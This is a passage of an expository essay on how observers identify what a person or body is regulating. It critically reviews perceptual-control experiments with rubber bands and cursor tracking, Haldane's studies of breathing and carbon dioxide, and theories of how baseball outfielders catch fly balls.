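The most common wrong answers were that the volunteer was drawing something, copying the demonstrator or doing the opposite of what the demonstrator did. Viewers saw a horse, a map of Crete and two kangaroos boxing. Others thought the volunteer was trying to lead, to stop the demonstrator from drawing, or to relax and let the pen glide. One suggested that the volunteer was keeping the rubber band under strain, which is at least a quantity someone could hold constant, but it was the wrong one.

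Willett and colleagues cite work by Schachner and Carey, who found that when people cannot otherwise explain a movement, they take the movement itself to be the goal. Viewers also expect people to move efficiently. In the experiments of *Perceptual teleology*, people watched a hand reach towards an object and disappear on the way, then touched the screen where they had last seen the hand. Their expectation that the hand would take an efficient path biased what they saw. Whether a path is efficient depends on the goal, so a pen that wanders all over a whiteboard may be moving efficiently if the goal is to draw a kangaroo rather than to reach a particular place.

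"Do the opposite" is a better answer than it looks, because it describes the volunteer's movements almost exactly. The viewers could not interfere, and the dot never moved in the film. If the dot had been on a slip of paper, someone in the room could have distinguished between the answers with two simple disturbances.

| Candidate purpose | The demonstrator stops moving | Somebody slides the dot to the left |
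|---|---|---|
| Draw a picture | Volunteer's pen carries on | No change |
| Do the opposite of the demonstrator | Pen stops | No change |
| Keep the band under strain | Pen stops | No change |
| Keep the knot over the dot | Pen stops | Pen moves left until the knot is over the dot again |

Stopping the demonstrator's pen rules out the picture but leaves the other three candidates. Sliding the dot identifies the knot as what is being controlled, but an observer who hasn't considered the knot has no reason to move the dot.

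### A model that draws without meaning to

To show that the drawing was a side effect, Willett and colleagues built a computer model of the volunteer. It has two control loops, one for the horizontal distance between knot and dot and one for the vertical distance. The horizontal loop works as follows, and the vertical one is identical.

Let *v* be the position of the volunteer's pen, *d* that of the demonstrator's pen and *k* that of the knot, with the dot at zero. The model takes the knot's position as

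*k* = *v* + *d*

At each step, the volunteer's pen moves part of the way towards *G*(*r* − *k*), where *r* is the reference value for the knot and *G* is the gain, the amount of output for each unit of error. This is the same slowed response that Powers used in his simulations. If the demonstrator's pen stays still for long enough, the volunteer's settles at

*v* = [*G*/(1 + *G*)] × (*r* − *d*)

With a gain of 30 and a reference value of zero, the volunteer's pen ends up at −30/31 times the demonstrator's position. Any good controller of the knot will therefore draw a reversed copy of whatever line the demonstrator draws.

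The researchers took the demonstrator's pen positions from the film frames, fed them to the model and adjusted its six parameters to match the volunteer. The model's pen movements correlated .98 with the volunteer's and typically differed from them by no more than about 3 per cent of their range. The model drew the same boxing kangaroos, although it had no reference value for a picture and sensed only the knot, not the demonstrator's pen.

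This shows that regulating the knot is enough to produce the drawing. It does not rule out mirroring, because a model that sensed the demonstrator's pen and moved the opposite way would draw nearly the same line. Willett and colleagues fitted only the knot model. They argued that the mirroring was unintended because the model could not sense the demonstrator's pen, but the volunteer could see it. The main reason to think the volunteer was regulating the knot is that someone had told him to.

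With the reference value set at the dot, the model's typical error was 7 per cent, more than twice the lowest it could achieve. Unexpectedly, the model fitted best with a reference value that put the knot 32 pixels to one side of the dot and 10 pixels from it vertically. The researchers attributed this offset to parallax, because the volunteer saw the board at an angle from which the knot appeared to be over the dot when it was not. The volunteer was keeping this view of the knot constant, while the camera recorded its actual position.

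An instruction is good evidence of what a person is regulating, but it can mislead. In *Just Following Instructions*, one of Marken's online demonstrations, a person is asked to control the size of a disk surrounded by other disks. The person seems to be doing this while the surrounding disks stay the same size. When they vary, it turns out that the person is regulating the relation between the target disk and its surroundings. The instructor would not have noticed the difference without changing the surrounding disks.

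### Writing "hello" without knowing it

A follow-up, *Observers fail to detect that behavior is the control of perception* (Mansell, Curtis and Zink, 2019), replaced the film with live observation. The 164 participants worked in pairs, with one person randomly assigned to be the actor and the other the observer. The actor used a mouse to keep a dot in the centre of a circle while the computer pushed the dot away. The observer watched the actor and the screen, which also showed the trace of the actor's mouse movements.

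The computer's pushes followed the shape of the word "hello" in joined-up writing, upside down and back to front. The actor had to make the opposite hand movements to cancel them, and these wrote "hello" the right way up. Most observers thought the actor had been told to write the word. The actors said their task was to hold the dot inside the circle, and did not know they had written a word. In the University of Manchester's *Theories underpinning psychological practice ‘wrong’*, Mansell describes an "almost 100% contradiction" between the two sets of answers.

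Powers's behavioural illusion explains the word, since whoever chooses the disturbance also chooses what the hand will write. The observers' guess was reasonable, because hands rarely write legible words by accident, but it was the experimenter who intended the word.

The result may not extend very far, because both studies used a task whose side effect was more striking than its purpose. Mansell argues, in the University of Manchester's *Study reveals how little we know about each other’s intentions*, that if people miss the purpose of such simple behaviour, they are even more likely to miss it in everyday life, where actions can be subtle or sophisticated. But everyday actions usually come with clues that a film of two pens lacks. Someone who sees a person carrying a suitcase to a bus stop has a good idea of what that person is doing, and can ask. Mansell also takes the 2019 result as a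 reason to re-evaluate stop-smoking programmes and most psychological therapies, but the experiment tested neither.

Other research has found onlookers doing better. *An action-observation method for studying social perception*, a review, describes an experiment in which observers watched people searching for something that the observers could not see. The observers were still sensitive to how much attentional effort the searchers were making, apparently because of the searchers' eye movements. Judging effort is different from working out what somebody is regulating, but the result suggests that people can perceive some of each other's mental states.

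The viewers of the rubber band film also did much better once they were given the right answer. None of the first group came up with the knot, yet most accepted it after a second look. In the online study, 68 per cent of the newcomers rated the correct answer as highly believable, about five times the proportion who had thought of it themselves. *Observers translate information about other agents' higher-order goals into expectations* (McDonough, Parrotta and colleagues, 2025) found that observers who know someone's goal can use it to anticipate movements. Working from the movements back to the goal is harder, because the observer first has to think of the goal. Belief after a suggestion is weak evidence on its own, though, because the researchers did not test whether viewers would also accept a plausible wrong answer.

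### Level with the target: distance or angle?

Psychologists who study tracking have far more data than the viewers of the film, but they too have to propose which variable the person is controlling. In a standard tracking task, a target moves up and down a screen, and the participant uses a mouse to keep a cursor level with it. The cursor sits to one side of the target and also moves only up and down. Researchers generally assume that the participant is trying to keep the vertical distance between the two at zero, and they measure performance by the average distance.

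Marken tested the assumption in a study published online in 2013. He pointed out that the participant might instead be regulating an angle, the slope of an imaginary line from the cursor to the target. If *t* is the height of the target, *c* the height of the cursor and *s* the horizontal gap between them, the two candidate variables are

distance: *p*₁ = *k*(*t* − *c*)

angle: *p*₂ = arctan[(*t* − *c*)/*s*]

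where *k* is a constant. (Marken sometimes writes the second with an arcsine, but the arctangent is the function that fits this triangle.) When the cursor is level with the target, both are zero. When the target moves, both change in the same direction, and as long as the horizontal gap stays the same, a given distance always corresponds to the same angle. A participant who keeps one near zero keeps the other near zero too. An observer could record such a task for a year without learning which of them the participant was regulating.

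Changing the horizontal gap changes the angle but not the vertical distance. If the cursor is 20 pixels too low, the angle is about 11 degrees with a gap of 100 pixels, and just over 1 degree with a gap of 980 pixels, the widest that Marken used.

The usual form of the test does not work here. The observer would disturb the angle by changing the gap and see whether the participant cancelled the effect, but the mouse moves the cursor only up and down, so the participant cannot change the gap. A wider gap also leaves the angle at zero when the cursor is already level, and otherwise only reduces the angle that a given vertical error produces.

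Marken therefore asked how each kind of controller would perform at different gaps. If the participant is regulating distance, the gap should make no difference. If the participant is regulating angle, a wider gap should make tracking worse, because the same vertical error produces a smaller angular error and so a weaker correction. For small errors the angle is roughly proportional to (*t* − *c*)/*s*, so doubling the gap halves the loop gain. If the loop gain is −30 at a gap of 100 pixels, it weakens to about −3 at 980. A target movement of 100 pixels would then leave the cursor about 25 pixels behind at the wider gap, compared with 3 at the narrower one.

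Two people, R.M. and M.T., each completed ten one-minute trials, one with an easy and one with a difficult target movement at each of five gaps. Marken then simulated a distance controller and an angle controller on the same target movements. To score each trial, he divided the variance of the vertical distance by the variance of the target's movement, which is what the distance's variance would have been if the participant had never touched the mouse. He took the negative logarithm of this ratio, so better tracking scored higher.

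Both participants tracked less accurately as the gap widened. The angle model's scores declined in the same way, while the distance model's stayed nearly flat. Averaged over the two participants, the squared correlation between human and model scores was .99 for angle and .51 for distance.

These figures overstate how well the angle model matched the participants, because a correlation compares only the pattern of the scores, not their level. The angle model tracked much more accurately than either participant at every gap. The .51 for distance is probably too high as well. In R.M.'s trials the distance model improved slightly with wider gaps, when it should have got worse, and squaring the correlation removes the minus sign that would show this.

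### Rescuing the distance model

A supporter of the distance model could reply that people may find it harder to compare the heights of two objects when they are far apart. Marken tried this by making the distance model unable to detect vertical errors below a certain size, a threshold that grew with the gap. After he had chosen suitable thresholds, the model matched the participants' scores well.

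The repair needed four extra parameters, one threshold for each of four gaps, and nothing in the model explained why the thresholds grew as they did. The angle model needed one extra parameter, the amount of random noise in its output. Marken set this to 3 per cent of the output's range at every gap, which brought the model's scores down to the participants' level. Even without the noise, the scores declined as the gap widened, because the gap is part of the formula for the angle.

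The angle model was therefore simpler, but the scores were no longer a reason to prefer it. Marken then compared each model's cursor movements with the participants' from moment to moment. The angle model matched them more closely at every gap, especially the wide ones. The two models had produced the same poor scores in different ways. With a wide gap, the participants' cursors strayed further to either side of the target, and so did the angle model's. But the distance model's cursor followed the target at a constant distance, as expected of a controller that does nothing until the error crosses a threshold.

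This comparison is the study's best evidence, and the method is useful wherever the participant cannot cancel a disturbance. The researcher builds a working model for each candidate variable and checks which one makes the same mistakes as the person. A close overall match is not enough to identify the variable. During 15 seconds of tracking at the widest gap, both of Marken's models stayed close to the human cursor, even though at most one of them could have been regulating the right variable. The .98 correlation for the rubber band model calls for the same caution, because that model was not compared with another.

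The evidence is too thin to support Marken's conclusion that the distance hypothesis can be rejected. There were only two participants, and one of them, R.M., shares Richard Marken's initials. If R.M. is Marken, he knew what each hypothesis predicted, although M.T.'s results showed the same pattern. Small samples are normal in this line of work. Thirteen studies that simulated tracking with models of this kind had 53 participants in total. The moment-by-moment comparison also relied on only five gaps per person, and on a two-sided test the difference for R.M. falls just short of significance at the 5 per cent level.

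The study also rejected only one version of the distance model, the one with a threshold. Errors in judging height might instead become more variable as the gap widens, which would make the cursor stray to both sides of the target, as the participants' cursors did. Or a person might sense the distance accurately but respond less strongly when the objects are far apart. If the response shrinks in proportion to the gap, the output depends on (*t* − *c*)/*s*, which for small errors is nearly identical to the angle model. The two differ noticeably only when the vertical error is large compared with the gap. With a gap of 100 pixels and an error of 100, the angle is 45 degrees, but the proportional rule would give a response equivalent to 57 degrees. People who track well seldom make errors that large, so the experimenter would have to cause them, perhaps by making the target jump suddenly.

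### Candidates that nobody has proposed

Angle and distance are not the only possibilities either. Human tracking lags behind an unpredictable target because nerves and muscles take time to respond, but the lag disappears when the target moves in a regular, repeating pattern. Many researchers have taken this as a sign that the brain builds predictive models of the world. Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, suggest that people instead see a moving target slightly ahead of where it is, by an amount that depends on its velocity. The participant would then be keeping the cursor level with this extrapolated position. Marken's comparison could not have favoured this possibility, because neither of his models included it. It is also compatible with his answer, since a person could regulate the angle between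 the cursor and the extrapolated position.

Even a simple display can contain several variables that a person might be controlling. In *Control of Perception*, an online demonstration, a rectangle varies in area, shape and tilt, and the user can control any one of the three by moving the mouse left or right. All three are functions of the same image, but an observer who thinks of the rectangle as a thing with a size may measure its area and never consider its tilt. In a similar example from Marken, a chess move may threaten a piece, strengthen the player's hold on the centre or set a trap. The opponent sees the move but has to think of the trap before guarding against it, and a beginner may not know that such a trap exists.

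Observers draw their candidates from what they can perceive, name or measure. Viewers of the rubber band film saw pictures and gestures because these are familiar things for a moving pen to produce. Tracking researchers measured vertical distance and scored their participants on it, which built the candidate into the data before anyone had tested it. The quantities physiologists can propose and test also depend partly on their instruments.

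If a test rejects every candidate on the list, the observer at least knows that something is missing. The error is harder to detect when a wrong candidate passes because it moves almost exactly with the right one. Vertical distance would have passed Powers's nine steps in an ordinary tracking task. It resists disturbance, the participant can see it, and covering the cursor would destroy control. Only changing the horizontal gap could have raised doubts, and Marken had a reason to change it because he had already thought of the angle as a candidate.

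## Breathing: oxygen, carbon dioxide or acidity

A person who cannot breathe soon dies from lack of oxygen, so oxygen is the obvious guess for what the body regulates when it adjusts breathing. The other old candidate is carbon dioxide, which the body produces as it uses oxygen. The two are hard to separate in everyday life, because breathing too little lowers oxygen and raises carbon dioxide in the lungs, and breathing hard does the reverse.

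Haldane (1922), in *Respiration*, recounts how he began to separate the effects of oxygen and carbon dioxide on breathing. He and Lorrain Smith wanted to know whether exhaled air contains an organic poison, so they breathed the air of a small airtight chamber until it went stale. They found no poison, but their breathing became noticeably heavier once carbon dioxide had reached about 3 per cent and oxygen had dropped from 21 per cent to about 17. At 6 per cent carbon dioxide and 13 per cent oxygen they were panting hard. When they absorbed the carbon dioxide with soda lime, they noticed no change until oxygen fell below about 14 per cent. When they left the carbon dioxide in and added oxygen, they panted just as much as before.

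Carbon dioxide was therefore what made them pant in stale air. The experiment did not show what the body was holding steady, because they had measured the air they breathed in, not the air in their lungs.

### Sampling the air in the lungs

Oxygen and carbon dioxide pass between air and blood in the alveoli, tiny sacs at the ends of the airways. In 1903 Haldane and J. G. Priestley, then a student at Oxford, began measuring the air there, and they published their method in the *Journal of Physiology* in 1905. They couldn't use the first part of a breath out, because much of it is fresh air that got no further than the windpipe and larger airways. The subject therefore breathed out sharply and deeply through a hose about four feet long and an inch wide, then closed the mouthpiece with his tongue. They then sampled the last air to leave the lungs through a narrow tube near the mouthpiece.

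Haldane later checked how deep the breath had to be. The sample contained 3.03 per cent carbon dioxide after he had breathed out 190 cubic centimetres, 5.04 per cent after 510, 5.51 per cent after 950 and 5.48 per cent after 1,350. The depth therefore made no difference beyond about 800 cubic centimetres.

Over some 20 months, the air in Haldane's lungs at rest averaged 5.63 per cent carbon dioxide, and the air in Priestley's averaged 6.28 per cent. Single readings rarely differed from these averages by more than half a percentage point. But the oxygen in their lungs was nearly as steady, so either gas could still have been the regulated variable.

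### Percentage and partial pressure

Gas analysis gives the percentage of each gas in a sample, but Paul Bert had shown in the 1870s that the effect of a gas on the body depends on its partial pressure, the part of the total pressure that this gas contributes. If the total pressure is 760 millimetres of mercury, water vapour in the moist lungs accounts for 47 millimetres at body temperature, which leaves 713 for the other gases. If the lung air, once dried, is 5.6 per cent carbon dioxide, the partial pressure of carbon dioxide is 5.6 per cent of 713, or 39.9 millimetres.

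At any one place, the weather changes air pressure too little for it to matter whether carbon dioxide is measured as a percentage or as a partial pressure. Haldane and Priestley therefore went down one of the deepest mines in Great Britain and up Ben Nevis, the country's highest mountain. The percentage of carbon dioxide in their lungs changed with the air pressure, but its partial pressure stayed about the same. They produced a larger change in pressure in a steel chamber at the Brompton Hospital in London, where doctors treated asthma with compressed air.

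| Lung air | Air pressure 765 mm | Air pressure about 1,260 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, Haldane | 5.62% | 3.42% |
| Carbon dioxide, Priestley | 6.41% | 3.64% |
| Partial pressure of carbon dioxide, Haldane | 40 mm | 41 mm |
| Partial pressure of carbon dioxide, Priestley | 46 mm | 44 mm |
| Partial pressure of oxygen, both men | 99 mm | 204 mm |

Leonard Hill and Greenwood later raised the pressure much further, to 4,640 millimetres of mercury, about six times normal air pressure. Hill's carbon dioxide fell from 4.7 per cent to 0.75 per cent, while its partial pressure was 33.5 millimetres at the start and 34.4 at the highest pressure, though it reached 40.7 at one pressure in between. Some of the scatter may come from rounding, since at 4,640 millimetres an error of 0.05 percentage points amounts to more than 2 millimetres.

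An observer who recorded only percentages would have concluded that the body lets its carbon dioxide fall to a sixth of the normal level. The constancy appears only when the percentages are converted to partial pressures. Percentages can also hide a disturbance. Air on the summit of Everest is 20.94 per cent oxygen, the same as at the coast, but *High-Altitude Illnesses* gives the air pressure at the summit as only 250 millimetres. Water vapour accounts for 47 of those millimetres in a breath, so the oxygen has a partial pressure of about 43 millimetres, compared with 149 at sea level.

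### What the pressure chamber could and could not show

Changing the air pressure is a good disturbance because the effect on breathing should depend on which quantity the body regulates. In the Brompton chamber, the two men would have had to breathe about two-fifths less air each minute to keep the percentage of carbon dioxide at its usual level, and about two-thirds less to keep the partial pressure of oxygen at 99 millimetres. Keeping the partial pressure of carbon dioxide constant would have required no change, and the measurements imply that their breathing hardly changed.

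Haldane took this as conclusive evidence that the body regulates the partial pressure of carbon dioxide. It rules out the two rivals, at least over this range, but it is weaker support for his own candidate than he thought. The reason lies in the equation that links breathing to carbon dioxide, which *Human adaptation to high‐altitude* gives as

ventilation = *K* × (carbon dioxide produced) / (partial pressure of carbon dioxide in the alveoli)

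where ventilation is the volume of air that reaches the alveoli each minute and *K* is a constant. The air pressure does not appear in it. If the men had simply gone on breathing the same volume each minute, with nothing regulating anything, the partial pressure of carbon dioxide would have stayed the same. Haldane conceded that a constant volume of breathing would have produced Hill and Greenwood's figures, but insisted that regulation was the real cause.

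The chamber disturbed the other candidate variables but not the partial pressure of carbon dioxide, so it could not be used to apply Powers's test to that variable.

### Disturbing carbon dioxide itself

Haldane and Priestley also disturbed carbon dioxide directly, by adding it to the air they breathed. If a person's breathing stays the same, the percentage in the lungs should rise by about as much as the percentage in the inhaled air. When Haldane inhaled air with 3.80 per cent carbon dioxide, the percentage in his lungs should have risen from 5.62 to about 9.4, but it rose only to 5.97. Extra breathing had cancelled about nine-tenths of the disturbance, which corresponds to a loop gain of roughly −10 in Powers's equations.

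Haldane calculated from these gas figures that his ventilation had risen to about 2.6 times its resting rate, so that figure is not independent evidence. But Campbell, Douglas and Hobson later measured the volume of air breathed and found that it rose by 10 litres a minute for each extra 2 millimetres of carbon dioxide pressure.

Control became much worse under a strong disturbance. When Priestley inhaled air containing 7.66 per cent carbon dioxide, the level in his lungs rose from 6.31 to 8.45 per cent, although he was breathing about eight times as much as at rest. No amount of breathing could have brought it back to normal, because the inhaled air contained more carbon dioxide than his lungs usually did.

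The results for oxygen were different. One subject breathed air containing anything from 6 to 80 per cent oxygen. At 80 per cent, the oxygen in his lungs was about five times the usual level, but his carbon dioxide was 5.84 per cent, against 5.54 in ordinary air. His breathing did not adjust to bring the oxygen back down. Carbon dioxide fell markedly, a sign of heavier breathing, only when the inhaled air contained less than about 12 or 13 per cent oxygen. When he inhaled 6.23 per cent oxygen, his carbon dioxide fell to 3.57 per cent.

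Haldane also disturbed his own breathing, deliberately taking anything from 3 to 36 breaths a minute without controlling their depth. The average carbon dioxide in his lungs stayed close to normal across this range, but rose to 6.16 per cent at 60 breaths a minute.

After about a minute of forced deep breathing, people commonly stop breathing for about a minute and a half. Some physiologists attributed this pause to the repeated stretching of the lungs, and others to an excess of oxygen. Haldane and his colleagues tested these explanations by adding carbon dioxide to the air their subjects breathed. When the air contained more than about 4.7 per cent carbon dioxide, no pause followed, however hard the subject had breathed. The pause appeared only when carbon dioxide in the lungs had fallen by more than 0.2 percentage points, so neither stretching nor extra oxygen was enough to cause it.

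### Carbon dioxide or acidity?

These experiments establish that the body regulates something closely related to carbon dioxide, but a sample from the lungs cannot show whether the sensors respond to the gas itself. Carbon dioxide passes easily through cell membranes, as *Hypercapnia from Physiology to Practice* describes, and reacts with water to form an acid. A rise in carbon dioxide therefore normally makes the blood and the fluid around brain cells more acidic.

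For blood, *The exercise hyperpnoea dilemma* expresses the relationship as

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀[bicarbonate / (0.03 × partial pressure of carbon dioxide)]

A lower pH means more acidity. With a typical bicarbonate concentration of 24 millimoles per litre and a carbon dioxide pressure of 40 millimetres of mercury, the pH is 7.40. At 60 millimetres, it drops to 7.22. As long as bicarbonate stays the same, each carbon dioxide pressure corresponds to exactly one pH, so an observer who changes only the carbon dioxide cannot tell which of the two the body is regulating.

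Changing the bicarbonate can show whether the body regulates carbon dioxide or pH. If an acid uses up half the bicarbonate, the pH at 40 millimetres of carbon dioxide falls to 7.10. A body that regulated carbon dioxide would breathe as before, whereas one that regulated pH would double its ventilation, lowering carbon dioxide to 20 millimetres and bringing the pH back to 7.40. Physiologists had some evidence of this kind before Haldane and Priestley began. Walter had found that acid poisoning greatly increases breathing. Geppert and Zuntz reported in 1888 that an animal breathed harder when they made its hind limbs work, although the carbon dioxide in its blood had fallen. They suspected an acid from the muscles.

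Hard exercise was also a problem for Haldane, because carbon dioxide alone could not account for the extra breathing. When Douglas walked at four miles an hour on grass, he produced about five times as much carbon dioxide as when standing, and the level in his lungs rose from 5.70 to 6.36 per cent. At the highest work rate he breathed 60.9 litres a minute, up from 37.3, yet the level was only 6.10 per cent. Krogh and Lindhard argued that the true level during exercise was below the resting one, and that measurements were too high partly because a sample takes half a second to collect. Haldane put the error from this delay at about 0.1 percentage points and accepted that some additional factor was involved.

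Another approach is to study the sensors. Those in the brain, called central chemoreceptors, include a group of brainstem cells known as the retrotrapezoid nucleus. According to *The Coding Logic of Interoception*, activating these cells with light made animals breathe harder, and destroying the cells abolished the breathing response to acid in the brain. The review reports that most researchers think these cells detect carbon dioxide mainly through pH. Two proteins in the cells, TASK-2 and GPR4, respond to acidity.

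A channel protein called connexin 26 also provides evidence that the body senses carbon dioxide directly. Carbon dioxide attaches to one amino acid in the protein and opens the channel. *CO2-dependent opening of connexin 43 hemichannels* explains that replacing this amino acid with one to which the gas cannot attach removes the response. *Criteria for central respiratory chemoreceptors* adds that cells with no sensitivity to carbon dioxide acquire it when made to produce connexin 26, and that the channel responds to the gas and not to acidity. This clearly separates the two candidates, but only for one protein. In anaesthetised rats, drugs that block connexins weakened the breathing response to 10 per cent carbon dioxide without affecting baseline breathing. This result does not show that connexin 26 was the connexin responsible, and 10 per cent is far more than an animal normally encounters.

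Reviewers disagree about how much weight to give this. *Role of Astrocytes in Central Respiratory Control* calls it one of the clearest cases of direct carbon dioxide sensing in the mammalian nervous system, whereas *The integrated brain network that controls respiration* says later studies found the interaction more complicated and probably dependent on context. *Update on vascular control of central chemoreceptors* (Moreira, Mulkey and Takakura, 2023) lists at least four proposed mechanisms, one of which involves the narrowing of nearby blood vessels. Acidity in the brainstem is the best-supported candidate for the main regulated variable in ordinary conditions, but it may not be the only one. If acidity is the main regulated variable, the carbon dioxide that Haldane measured in the lungs tracks it in the way that the air temperature in the middle of a room tracks the temperature at the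 thermostat's sensor.

### High altitude

The most important chemoreceptors outside the brain are the carotid bodies, small organs beside the main arteries of the neck that respond to low oxygen in the blood. They have little influence on breathing at sea level. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is already nearly full there, so breathing more would add little oxygen. At high altitude, the carotid bodies drive most of the initial increase in breathing.

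This is why carbon dioxide does not stay constant on a high mountain. On the 1911 expedition to Pike's Peak in Colorado, at 4,300 metres, Haldane and his colleagues found that carbon dioxide had fallen and oxygen in the lungs had risen because they were breathing more. According to *The human side of hypoxia-inducible factor*, breathing usually increases within minutes, partly subsides, and after an hour or two begins a further rise that lasts several days.

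Mountain air has both lower pressure and less oxygen than sea-level air, and Boycott and Haldane separated the two effects in a steel chamber. As long as they added enough oxygen, the carbon dioxide pressure in Boycott's lungs stayed steady down to an air pressure of 300 millimetres of mercury, less than half the pressure at sea level. The fall in carbon dioxide on mountains is therefore due to lack of oxygen, not low pressure.

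A simple calculation shows what would happen if the body defended its usual carbon dioxide level everywhere. The partial pressure of oxygen in the lungs is approximately

oxygen inhaled − (carbon dioxide in the lungs / 0.8)

because the body produces about 0.8 molecules of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen it uses. At sea level this gives 149 − 40/0.8, or 99 millimetres, the value in the Brompton table. On the summit of Everest it would give 43 − 50, which is less than zero. Nobody could survive there with a carbon dioxide pressure of 40 millimetres. From measurements on Himalayan climbers, *Respiratory and circulatory control at high altitudes* extrapolates to about 10 millimetres of carbon dioxide and 30 of oxygen at the summit. If a resting climber produces carbon dioxide at the normal rate, that means breathing four times as much air as at sea level.

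It would be misleading to say simply that oxygen becomes the regulated variable, since on Everest neither gas is anywhere near its sea-level value. Haldane thought that lack of oxygen lowers the level of carbon dioxide that stimulates breathing, and that carbon dioxide still regulates breathing around this lower level. On that view the reference value has changed and the regulated variable has not. One could equally say that the body senses two variables and responds to both. In the simplest case, breathing depends on the sum of two errors:

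*a*(*C* − *C*₀) + *b*(*O*₀ − *O*)

where *C* and *O* are the levels of carbon dioxide and oxygen, *C*₀ and *O*₀ their reference values, and *a* and *b* the strengths of the two responses. The same expression can be written as

*a*(*C* − *C*₁), with *C*₁ = *C*₀ − (*b*/*a*)(*O*₀ − *O*)

which describes a controller of carbon dioxide whose reference value falls as oxygen falls. No record of gases and breathing could distinguish the two descriptions, because they are the same equation. The existence of a separate oxygen sensor in the neck favours the first as an account of the mechanism.

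A careful observer at sea level could raise a subject's oxygen several times over, or lower it by a third, and see almost no response, then conclude that the body does not defend oxygen. That conclusion would hold for the range tested but not on Everest. The encyclopedia entry *Haldane, John Scott* similarly calls the 1905 theory much oversimplified but correct except under extreme conditions.

### Blackouts without breathlessness

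Carbon dioxide is normally a good proxy for oxygen. Haldane credits Miescher with seeing in 1885 that carbon dioxide protects people from lack of oxygen as long as they breathe ordinary air, since anything that interferes with breathing raises carbon dioxide as it lowers oxygen. Carbon dioxide also matters in its own right, because breathing more than about 10 per cent of it causes stupor even when there is plenty of oxygen.

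The protection fails when something removes carbon dioxide without supplying oxygen. A swimmer who breathes hard before a long underwater swim may halve the carbon dioxide in the lungs, from 40 millimetres to 20. By the formula above, this raises oxygen only from 99 millimetres to 124, and the haemoglobin was already nearly full. The swimmer then uses up oxygen while carbon dioxide builds back up to the level that triggers the urge to breathe. Oxygen can fall low enough to cause a blackout before the swimmer feels a strong need to surface.

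Air with almost no oxygen is dangerous for a similar reason. The lungs keep removing carbon dioxide, so the person does not feel short of breath. Haldane found that people breathing air with 2 per cent oxygen lost consciousness quite suddenly after about 50 seconds, before they had time to notice any increase in their breathing.

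## Running to catch a fly ball: three theories that predict the same path

A baseball outfielder who runs a long way to catch a high fly ball usually arrives just as it comes down. A film of the ball and the runner fits several explanations. She may have worked out where the ball would land and gone there, or she may have run so that the ball kept moving steadily in her field of view, without ever knowing where it would land. Psychologists call this the outfielder problem. Ordinary catches do little to solve it because the theories predict nearly the same run and nobody can alter the path of a real ball once it has left the bat.

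### Working out where the ball will land

The most natural explanation is that the fielder predicts where the ball will land. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes a version by Saxberg, in which the fielder perceives the ball's initial direction, speed and angle, and the brain uses them to simulate the flight. The fielder then runs to the predicted spot and waits. According to *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running*, Chodosh and colleagues held a similar view and cited Willie Mays, who turned his back on a long fly ball in the 1954 World Series, ran straight to the fence and caught the ball over his shoulder.

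The prediction has to be very accurate. In an example from McLeod and Dienes (1996), a ball that leaves at 45 degrees and about 24 metres per second lands 45 metres away. In a vacuum it would travel about 59 metres, so a fielder who ignored air resistance would end up 14 metres out of place. If the ball leaves 2 metres per second slower or faster, it lands about 5 metres nearer or farther.

McLeod and Dienes found that fielders usually run through the catching place at the moment the ball gets there. This counts against the idea that they run to the spot and wait, but a fielder who knew where the ball would land could also time her run to arrive with it.

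### Keeping the ball rising at a steady rate

Seville Chapman proposed a different explanation in the *American Journal of Physics* in 1968, based on the elevation angle α between the horizontal and the fielder's line of sight to the ball. The tangent of α is the ball's height above eye level divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder.

Suppose the ball leaves the bat at eye level and returns to eye level after a time *T*. Let *u* be its horizontal speed and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Without air resistance, its height at time *t* is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*). For a fielder who stands at the landing point, its horizontal distance is *u*(*T* − *t*). Dividing the height by the distance cancels the factor (*T* − *t*) and leaves

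tan α = *gt*/(2*u*)

which rises at a constant rate. For a fielder who stands anywhere else along the ball's path, the rate changes. The table gives tan α for a ball that lands 45 metres away after 3 seconds, with *g* rounded to 10.

| Seconds after the hit | Fielder 40 m away (ball passes overhead) | Fielder 45 m away (ball arrives at eye level) | Fielder 50 m away (ball lands in front) |
|---|---|---|---|
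| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 2.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The fielder can therefore tell which way to run. According to *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics*, the ball will go over her head if tan α is accelerating and land in front of her if it is decelerating. Running back slows the rise of tan α and running forward speeds it up, which gives a negative feedback loop. In this theory, known as optical acceleration cancellation, the regulated variable is the acceleration of tan α and the reference value is zero.

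This strategy leads to a catch. Suppose the fielder runs so that tan α always equals *kt*, for some constant *k*. Her horizontal distance from the ball is its height above eye level divided by tan α. When the ball comes down to eye level at time *T*, that height is zero but tan α is *kT*, which is not zero. The distance must therefore be zero, so she has reached the ball. This argument does not depend on the shape of the flight, so the strategy works despite air resistance, as McLeod and Dienes also note. Chapman wrongly believed that the air had a negligible effect, according to *Paradoxical pop-ups* (McBeath, Nathan and colleagues, 2008). The fielder does need to be fast enough, and the strategy does not predict where or when the ball will land.

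### Keeping the image on a straight line

A fielder can use Chapman's strategy to decide whether to run forward or back, but many balls also go to one side. In 1995 McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser proposed that fielders run so that the ball's image travels along a straight line in their field of view. This is the linear optical trajectory theory.

To see how it works, imagine a flat upright screen in front of the fielder, facing the batter. Let *y* be the ball's height above eye level, *x* its distance to one side of the line from fielder to batter, and *z* its distance along that line. The ball's image on the screen is *y*/*z* up and *x*/*z* across, so it moves along a straight line from the batter as long as *y*/*x* stays constant. If that ratio is 2, the ball is 5 metres to one side when it is 10 metres above eye level, half a metre to one side when it is 1 metre above, and not to the side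 at all when it reaches eye level. The image must also keep rising, which ensures that *z* shrinks to zero as well.

The abstract of *How baseball outfielders determine where to run to catch fly balls* argues that people seem unable to judge accelerations accurately, and that keeping a line straight avoids this difficulty. In *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy*, Zaal, Bongers and colleagues (2012) objected to a similar argument by other researchers, because how well people detect acceleration in a laboratory judgement may not show what they can use while running.

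For a ball hit straight at the fielder, the straight-line theory makes no separate prediction. For balls to the side, supporters of acceleration cancellation add a second rule, such as keeping the ball's horizontal direction constant or making it change at a steady rate. The two theories then differ on whether running forward or back is independent of running sideways.

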